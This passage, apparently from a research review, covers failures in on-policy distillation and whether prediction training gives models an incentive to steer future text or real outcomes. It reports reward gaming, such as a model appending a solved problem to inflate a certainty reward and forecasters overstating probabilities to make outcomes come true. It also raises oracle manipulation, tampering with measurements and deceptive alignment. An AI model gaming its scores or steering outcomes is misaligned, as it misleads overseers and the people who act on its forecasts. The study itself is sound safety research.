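They describe both as shortcuts that the student exploits. However, their published update also gives each token its own score. A filler token gets no reward for diluting earlier penalties, although the extra length reduces the weight of those penalties in the average. Training would create a direct incentive to pad if it rewarded every token with the average for the whole response (derived here).

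Wang and colleagues tried two ways of limiting extreme scores. One clips them at fixed bounds, and the other replaces a score A with sign(A) · log(1 + |A|), which shrinks large values but keeps their order. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on seven math tests rose from 28.1% to 28.6% with clipping and 30.4% with the logarithm. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 26.7% to 28.1% with clipping, which also shortened the responses, and to 26.8% with the logarithm.

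### Testing the predictability explanation

If high scores on predictable tokens cause the loops, ignoring those tokens during training should make responses shorter. Yu and colleagues came close to testing this, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. In one version, they trained the student only on the 20% of tokens it most overproduced compared with the teacher. This should exclude most tokens in an established loop, because the two models agree on them.

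The table gives average accuracy on nine math tests and the average length of a response:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 6.9 | 22,400 |
| Only the most overproduced tokens | 14.6 | 29,700 |
| The same, with a bounded penalty | 18.6 | 23,600 |
| Only tokens the student underproduces | 18.3 | 13,900 |
| Bounded penalty and underproduced tokens | 20.3 | 7,300 |

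Responses got longer when training ignored the predictable tokens, so the scores on those tokens can't be the main reason for the length. Teaching the student tokens that it rarely produces but the teacher gives high probability did shorten responses. The researchers did this by training the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the student's probabilities were furthest from the teacher's.

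The weight of this extra loss had a large effect on response length but little on accuracy. At a quarter of the standard weight, responses averaged 26,900 tokens and accuracy was still 20.1%. At twice the standard weight, responses averaged 5,100 tokens and accuracy was 19.2%. The output also became more varied as the weight increased, with the share of distinct four-token sequences rising from 0.145 at the lowest weight to 0.417 at the highest.

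One of the tokens that this student rarely writes is probably the teacher's marker for the end of a response.

### Mismatched end-of-text tokens

A model stops by writing a special token. Base models usually learn a token that marks the end of a document, while chat models often learn another that marks the end of a turn. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference alone can make distillation fail.

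Suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8. The teacher is also likely to stop, but it gives 0.9 to its own end token and only 0.001 to the student's. When the student stops, its end token scores log(0.001/0.8) = −6.7, and training makes stopping less likely. If the program first adds the probabilities of both end tokens, the score is log(0.901/0.8) = 0.12, and training makes stopping slightly more likely (derived here).

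Yang and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student Yu's group also used, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student's probability for its own end token, measured where its responses finished or reached the length limit, fell from about 0.8 to almost zero during training. The student gave the teacher's end token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, so it practically never generated that token and never received a score for it. Many responses reached the correct answer early and then continued with redundant or repetitive text until they hit the limit.

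Letting the program stop at either token made almost no difference, because the student still never wrote the second token and training still penalized the first. Three other fixes changed the scores. One moved all of the teacher's stopping probability to the student's end token, another added up the probabilities of the two tokens in both models, and the last also limited the student to a single end token. All three brought response lengths much closer to the teacher's. Adding up the probabilities also worked in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though Llama's responses stayed noticeably longer than its teacher's. The Gemma teacher and student had the same official end tokens but had learned to favor different ones.

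This finding changes how to read Yu and colleagues' results. Their student and a close relative of their teacher have mismatched end tokens, and their remedy would teach the student the right end token even if the student never wrote it. That may account for much of the fall in length (derived here), but they did not test this. Their experiment in which the teacher continued the student's loops is still valid, because it doesn't depend on how the loops began.

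The end tokens cannot explain every case, either. Yang and colleagues also trained K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from its pretrained version. With the end tokens aligned, its responses grew longer at first, levelled off, and later grew again until almost all of them reached the length limit. The researchers do not explain the second rise. They suggest that the early growth occurs because the token-by-token update omits the future mismatch that a student avoids by stopping. The exact gradient would include that mismatch and so push harder towards stopping.

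### The direction of the divergence

The problem with end tokens reflects a general weakness of reverse KL. It weights every token by the student's own probability, so a token the student never writes has almost no influence. Forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities as weights instead. For an end token with a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 10⁻¹¹ under the student, forward KL raises the token's score in the student's output layer with a gradient of about 0.9. With reverse KL, the gradient is below a billionth, even if training considers the whole vocabulary (derived here).

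*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the direction of the divergence and the source of the context as separate choices. It reports that, for long responses, mixing forward and reverse KL with a high weight on forward KL kept length from growing and entropy from falling, with little or no loss of accuracy. Mixtures with mostly reverse KL stayed unstable. A second remedy started with short responses and allowed longer ones only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. This raised average accuracy by 3.6 points and made responses about a third as long, compared with a fixed limit of 4,096 tokens.

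### Teachers that would keep writing

A teacher may also assign a low probability to stopping where the student ends its answer. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (Chen, Yao and Kong, 2026) examined 47 points at which a Qwen3-1.7B student had ended its response. The student's median probability of stopping there was 0.991, while the teacher's was 0.002, even with both end tokens counted. The teacher's median probability of stopping at the ends of its own answers was 0.993, but those answers were long. Most of the student's responses that later reached the length limit were not exact loops, but repeated self-corrections with phrases such as "Wait, no."

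Some of these experiments used responses that the student had written before training began, so its new habits couldn't affect its training data. This rules out the feedback that Luo and colleagues describe. Even so, after 16 updates, between 38 and 46 of 64 test responses hit the length limit, compared with 3 before training. The loss was enough to cause the failure without any change in the contexts.

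Other tests show that the text before the end token matters too. Removing the loss at the final end token only slowed the decline, and 34 of 64 responses still hit the limit. The student never trained on that token, so the loss on earlier tokens must have made it less likely to stop. In another run, where the student kept writing new responses, the researchers added a loss that rewarded stopping wherever a response had ended. The median probability of stopping at those points stayed above 0.999. No test response hit the limit after 25 steps, but 27 of 128 did after 50. The student was still very likely to stop when it reached a natural end, but it reached fewer of them.

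Replacing the teacher with a version of Qwen3-4B that writes shorter answers helped more. After 100 steps, 21 of 256 test responses hit the limit, compared with 59 with the original teacher and 8 before training. But the improvement in accuracy disappeared, with 119 correct answers, compared with 132 with the original teacher and 120 before training. The new teacher was weaker at mathematics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter answers from that of worse teaching.

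The number format used in testing can hide a collapse. Chen and colleagues normally ran their models with 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds away most of the small weight changes from a few updates. Eight models trained for four updates hit the limit on 11 to 18 of 128 problems when run in 16-bit, and on 76 to 92 when run in 32-bit.

Some teachers discourage repetition. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on simple arithmetic problems, combining distillation with a reward for correct final answers. The gradient from the reward was about 10,000 times as large as the gradient from the teacher, whose training signal favored brief answers. The student began to check the same sum repeatedly, and its average reward fell to 0.072. Rescaling the two signals restored the teacher's influence and raised the reward to 0.822.

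### Staying close to the original model

He and colleagues tried two remedies when using a teacher model that produced overly long outputs. Removing the loss on end tokens slowed the growth in length, but truncation still rose sharply late in training. Adding a reference KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced truncation to almost zero.

On ProofBench, a test of mathematical proofs, the original student scored 21.7. Removing end-token losses raised the score to 38.1 and adding the penalty raised it to 38.5, so the penalty's clearest benefit was stability. Using both remedies raised the score to 44.5. For a different student, GLM-4.7-Flash, the researchers compared three penalty weights alongside the end-token remedy. The student scored 37.2 with a weight of 0.5, 39.7 with 1.0, and 38.0 with 1.2. The score fell at 1.2 perhaps because the strongest penalty kept the student from learning as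 much.

Chen and colleagues used the same weight of 0.5 and found no visible effect. After 50 steps, 13 of 128 responses hit the limit with the penalty and 11 without it. Their distillation loss covered the whole vocabulary and was much larger, so the penalty's gradient was 1.4% as strong as the distillation gradient at the first step and 13% at the fiftieth. The same weight can therefore make the penalty strong in one method but negligible in another.

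### Rewarding certainty directly

Some reinforcement learning methods reward certainty on purpose. In 2025, Shivam Agarwal and colleagues used low entropy as the only reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, without any correct answers, did as well as or better than models trained on 60,000 labelled examples. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Their method did as well on math tests as training with correct answers, and better on code.

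These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so gains must come from abilities the model already had. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each question, one of them right, and it chooses the right one 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. If it had favored the right answer on only 30% of the questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 30% (derived here).

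Distillation can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The distilled students did clearly better than the original model with 64 attempts or fewer, but the original caught up when given more. Distillation had mostly made the students better at producing solutions that the original model could already find.

Longer training that rewards certainty often makes a model perform worse. In 2025, Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues found that several such rewards improved base models at first but later made them worse than before training. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. In 2026, Bingxiang He and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in performance across a range of methods. Training helped when the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the model than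 on the training settings.

It also matters whether the model that computes the reward changes during training. When Xuandong Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to compute the reward, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy text raised its average certainty, responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the model computing the reward changed along with the trained model.

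## Whether these losses teach a model to steer its own future

A story that ends in "a a" is harmless, but the incentive behind it would matter in a system whose predictions people act on. A forecaster that scores better when events are easy to predict can raise its score by making them more predictable. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether training on prediction rewards a model only for matching what comes next or also for changing it.

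### Why a predictor's indifference matters

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. For example, if a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people may buy shares and may push prices up, making the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy.

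The worry also affects plans for using language models safely. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues propose getting difficult work out of a model by having it predict, for instance, what human researchers would write. Their proposal assumes that the model makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Without that assumption, a sufficiently capable predictor might have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its predictions.

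*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls a model consequence-blind if it chooses outputs without regard to their effects. Such a model has no reason to gather resources, resist being shut down or feign good behaviour as a means to something else. This removes one source of danger, but the model can still write text in which somebody does these things, because it predicts people and people do them.

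### Blind to consequences, but not to the future

The 2023 argument for consequence-blindness is that a model's predictions cannot change its training text. The best prediction so depends only on how likely each token is in that text, not on what would happen if a program later added the token to a document and continued from there.

A model can still compute information about later text. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next token is almost certainly "is", yet experiments on factual recall found that models already retrieve facts about the tower at that point, including its location. Wu and colleagues measured this kind of preparation by cutting gradients between positions.

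A training loss that does not reward steering can still produce a model that steers, because training may not produce the behavior that minimizes the loss. The loss does penalize steering, but the penalty for a small amount is very small. If a model of the small language wrote "a" 12% of the time instead of 10%, its loss on the first token would rise by only 0.002 nats, while the average uncertainty of the second token in its own writing would fall by 0.092 nats (derived here). Imperfect training could leave a slight bias of this kind in place, whatever caused it.

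### A shared representation and two predictors

In symbols, Oesterheld's three-component model has a shared part f, which digests the context x, and two smaller parts, g₁ and g₂, which predict z₁ and z₂:

y = f(x),

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y),

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁).

Training updates f and g₁ to lower the loss on z₁, and f and g₂ to lower the loss on z₂. Because g₂ receives the real z₁ from the data, training does not push g₁ to favour a value that makes z₂ easy to predict.

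Oesterheld also considers whether g₁ might pass on a message instead of choosing an easy case. Let x be 10, z₁ the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89. Suppose g₁ can compute these numbers and g₂ can't. If g₁ wrote 55.0000000000034, g₂ could find the 34 in the decimals and add it to 55 to get 89. Training doesn't teach g₁ to do this, since g₂ receives the true 55. Even if g₂ received g₁'s output, g₁'s weights would still train only on the loss for z₁, which would remove the extra digits.

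The shared component f is different because it trains on both losses. If g₁'s output enters g₂ during training, the gradient of the loss on z₂ can flow back through that output and train f to influence it. A stop-gradient on g₁'s output blocks this path, so the loss on z₂ trains f only through the information that g₂ receives directly from f.

f's gain from this influence depends on the target. If z₂ still comes from a real document, an easy first token does not make z₂ easier to predict, but an informative one can. Suppose the context determines whether the second token is "yes" or "no", each equally common, but g₂ is too weak to work out which. The first token is one of two synonyms that real writers choose between with equal probability. The model could write one synonym before "yes" and the other before "no", which would let g₂ predict the second token but make the first prediction worse.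 If training minimizes the plain sum of the two losses, the first loss rises by more than the second falls, so choosing the synonyms equally often remains best. If the second loss counts double, the model minimizes the total by writing the matching synonym about 90% of the time (derived here).

The multi-token designs fit this scheme. With independent heads, g₂ receives only y. DeepSeek-V3's chained module is almost exactly Oesterheld's model, with the trunk as f and the real next token as z₁. g₁'s output doesn't reach the second loss in either design, so neither rewards steering.

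Scheduled sampling feeds the model's own token into g₂, but no gradient flows back through that token to f unless a developer adds a gradient through sampling. Even with that gradient, the model of the small language moved slightly away from the dull pair "a a" when the target was real. Training pulls the model towards "a a" only when the target for the second token depends on the first token the model wrote and the first token gets credit for the second's score. Kirchenbauer's teacher labels meet the first condition but not the second.

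Reinforcement learning on whole responses goes further than Oesterheld's scheme because the final reward also updates g₁. It therefore rewards choosing early tokens for their consequences. Whether the model learns to prefer predictable text or, say, correct proofs depends on what the reward measures.

### Training on text that models have influenced

The 2023 argument assumes that training text is independent of the model, and the post lists reasons to doubt this. Language models now write a growing share of the text that later models train on, and developers train models to treat themselves as AI assistants. The post also claims that larger models often seem to notice that they are continuing generated text instead of human writing. Several readers doubted this claim and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

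Training on generated text does not by itself reward a model for steering its future. Each document is fixed before the model trains on it, even if an earlier version of the same model wrote it. The generated text changes the distribution the model learns to match, as happens when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, but the loss gives no token credit for its effect on a future dataset.

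Selection between models can supply the credit that training does not. For example, there could be two lines of models for the small language, in which each new model trains on text from its predecessor and developers test it on more of that text. One line writes "a" first 10% of the time and the other 20%, so their lowest possible losses are 4.470 and 4.185 nats, respectively. A developer who keeps the line with the lower loss will keep the one whose text is more predictable, and can repeat this choice in every generation, even though each model was trained only to match fixed text (derived here).

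### A unit test for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of effect experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a news recommendation system that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is "present" whenever doing so would improve the score, but it stays "hidden" if the learning method never responds to it.

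They built two simple tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the total squared error. The correct prediction is always zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total loss of 2. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25 (derived here).

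The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The agent should consider only the current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. It fails if it cooperates, because it is then giving up current reward to improve its own future situation.

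Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. The individual learners and the performance measure stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the tests. Population-based training ranked each learner by its latest score, which was better if the learner had happened to create favourable conditions for itself.

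A longer time horizon explains only part of this. Population-based training also produced failures when it made a selection after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that learners that cooperate now tend to have cooperated before, and so are benefiting from their earlier cooperation. Selection then favours them without any lookahead. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each move, can make a similar mistake when the agent mostly repeats its previous move. In three of five runs with no outer process and no weight on future rewards, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

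The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the conditions it created. This brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary learners, although up to 20% cooperation remained with small populations and very frequent selection. In a larger simulation of news recommendation, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more, and context swapping did not work. The simulation was built so that recommendations change users, so it shows how a learning method can increase such changes but does not measure how large they are in real services.

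In language model training, the corresponding precaution would be to compare candidate models on text that none of them influenced. The two unit tests are less suited to checking a finished language model, because they evaluate learning methods. If the tests were given to a finished model as prompts, a prompt might fail to convey the goal, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating people who would cooperate.

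### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper loss is guaranteed to reward true probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The guarantee fails for performative predictions, which influence what they predict. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed in a simple model that strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating events, and constructed other rules that remove this reward there.

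Suppose a forecaster says that a share price will rise with probability p, and investors react so that the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. The forecast matches the true probability only when p is two thirds. Treutlein and Hudson call such a forecast a fixed point. Under the logarithmic loss, it has an average loss of 0.637 nats. A forecast of 96% has a lower average loss, 0.448 nats, even though the true probability is then 87%. The forecaster does better by overstating the probability, because the overstatement makes the outcome more certain (derived here).

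*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is a general problem. If a forecast has only limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point for yes-or-no questions, but no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so a better loss formula is unlikely to solve the problem completely (derived here).

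Changing the gradient has a larger effect. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson distinguish two kinds of solution. A "performatively optimal" forecast, like the 96% in the share example, scores best when its influence on the outcome is counted. A "performatively stable" forecast, like the two thirds, scores best when the outcome it leads to is held fixed. Training with a stop-gradient between the forecast and its effects treats each observed outcome as given, so it can settle only on a performatively stable forecast. A forecaster who starts at 96% and adopts the true frequency after each round moves to 87%, then 81%, then 77%, and eventually to two thirds.

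The protection disappears if the gradient passes through sampling, or if a search over training settings selects for the total score, so that the model is rewarded for how its forecast affects the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson mention both cases, citing Krueger and colleagues for the second.

If a model's own samples are its only training documents, every distribution is a fixed point, so training on them with a stop-gradient leaves the model unchanged on average (derived here).

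A forecast can still do harm under a stop-gradient, because the forecaster still influences events and, if there are several fixed points, may settle on a bad one. Which one it reaches depends on its starting point and the details of training. Treutlein and Hudson consider oracles safest when they predict only things they cannot influence, and prefer a stop-gradient where that is impossible. One precaution is to train only on forecasts that nobody read before the event.

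### Asking a model to forecast its own forecasts

*Recursive forecasting* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a training scheme in which a model's target is its own later output. The scheme is meant for a model that tries to score well only on checks that happen soon after it answers. Such a model might forecast next week's events accurately but give answers that only sound impressive about events months away, because nobody can check those in time.

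The proposal breaks a long forecast into short ones. To forecast a November election, the developers ask the model in August what it will say in September about its October forecast. In September, they ask what it will forecast in October, and they score the August answer against this reply. In October, they ask who will win and score the September answer against that forecast. After the election, they score the October forecast against the result.

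The last step compares the October forecast with the real result, so the October forecast has to be accurate, the September forecast has to match an accurate forecast, and so on back to August. Without this step, a model that answered "90%" every time would have no error, whatever the real chances were. The score would measure only how well the model predicts its own output, as it does when a language model is rewarded for the probability it assigns to its own text.

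Redwood Research compares this to temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Its update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) the next one, r any reward received in between, γ the weight on the future and α the size of the step. In the election example, r is zero until the end and γ is one, so each estimate moves towards the next. The update changes the earlier estimate and treats the later one as a fixed target.

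Errors can build up along the chain. If every forecast has the same slight optimistic bias, the August forecast must predict a September forecast that is already too optimistic, and then adds its own bias. According to Redwood Research, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps under a squared-error score, but exponentially under a logarithmic one. Actual training would push against the bias at each step. The proposal does not depend on training alone, because the hope is also to get good forecasts by explaining the rules to an already capable model. It has no experimental results yet.

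Checking the chain against the real outcome stops protecting it if the forecast can change that outcome. In Redwood Research's example, several AI companies ask the model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that most will speed up, each company decides that it must speed up too, and the forecast comes true. The final check then rewards the model for predicting an outcome it helped to cause. The problem would be worse if the model also took other actions between forecasts or tampered with the measurements that decide its score. Redwood Research therefore recommends the method mainly for questions whose outcomes the model's answers barely affect.

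### A test on InstructGPT

In 2022, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment looked for steering in real language models. They expected to find it in OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained further on complete responses. In each test, they gave the model two statements labelled A and B, one harmless and one false or offensive, and told it to choose between them with equal probability. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two letters.

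Murphy and Kinniment used more than 1,000 prompts, built from about 32 pairs of statements and 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless statement. The original GPT-3 models stayed close to even odds on average, as did the InstructGPT models when the two statements were of the same kind. Because many prompts shared wording, they advised readers to treat the margins of error as wider than the charts show.

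The letters themselves are neutral, so the researchers first concluded that the models were avoiding what they would have to write after the letter. They later withdrew that conclusion because the offensive statement was already in the prompt, right next to its letter. A model could have learned to avoid letters that appear beside offensive text without anticipating that it would have to write the statement.

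How OpenAI trained the models also complicates the result. Most of the InstructGPT models in the test learned by imitating human demonstrations and model samples that human raters had given the highest score. The researchers had assumed they were trained with reinforcement learning. Training on samples chosen this way can produce steering even with an ordinary next-token loss. Suppose a model starts half its answers with A and half with B, and raters accept 10% of the answers that begin with A and 90% of those that begin with B. Then 90% of the accepted answers begin with B, and imitating them teaches the model to prefer B from the first token (derived here).

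Murphy and Kinniment planned a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would require the model to repeat the chosen statement in full, while others would require only its letter. If the models avoided the offensive option more strongly when the prompt required them to repeat it, this would be better evidence that later tokens were influencing the choice. The researchers had started the experiment and promised to publish the results, but as of October 2026, the posts listed under Kinniment's name on the forum LessWrong include no follow-up.

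They also passed on an idea that suits plain next-token models better. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and in one of those cases it is followed by a very rare symbol and then a long row of "a"s. A model that only predicts should give the symbol a probability of about one in 10,000 after "this". A much higher probability would suggest that the model favours the symbol because the row after it is easy to predict. The small language's dull pair presents the same choice. Finding suitable cases would mean searching an enormous training set, and an undertrained model could get the frequency wrong for unrelated reasons.

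### What short-sighted tokens say about long-term aims

Some readers of the InstructGPT experiment questioned whether it measured anything important for safety. One pointed out that beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and picks the most probable complete one, would remove most short-sightedness within a sentence. Adding such a search seems unlikely to turn a harmless model into one with plans for the world. Predicting one token at a time also doesn't prevent a model from writing out a long-term plan if it is predicting a planner.

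Another objection is that, by the chain rule, a model that looks ahead and a model that considers only the next token have the same ideal predictions when the loss is proper and the text is fixed. When the loss is not proper, a bias towards some first token could have many causes, and "thinking ahead" may not be the most useful description of it.

A third reader doubted that the distinction between myopic and non-myopic models could be applied consistently. A prompt might state that the assistant never says anything offensive. A good next-token predictor would then avoid a letter that leads to an offensive statement, because that letter is unlikely in such a conversation. Fine-tuning can build the same expectation into the weights without a prompt. The two models' outputs would look the same, yet the researchers would call only one of them non-myopic. The reader thought the real concern was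 deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect other aims, and doubted that token-level myopia was among its most important risk factors.

Murphy and Kinniment answered that a model must be able to give up something now for a later gain before it can deceive its developers in that way. They also argued that checking for any lookahead at all may be easier than measuring how far it extends. These are reasonable grounds for using the test as an early warning, but a positive result is only weak evidence that a model could carry out such deception, because giving up accuracy on one token for a better sentence is far from pursuing an aim across months.

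Training on short interactions can still affect more than the behaviour it rewards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training a language model, Kimi K2.6, with reinforcement learning on games in which it faces a copy of itself. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely, including on abstract questions, to endorse causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes. This result makes it harder to assume that the effects of such training stay within the game, although an opinion about decision theory is not a long-term aim.

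To test whether a model has longer aims, researchers would need to study its behaviour across separate conversations, for example whether it accepts a worse score in one to gain in another. Ordinary next-token training doesn't reward this, and neither do the multi-token losses, which cover only a few tokens of the same document. Murphy and Kinniment suggested such a test for future work and said that a positive result from GPT-3 would greatly surprise them.
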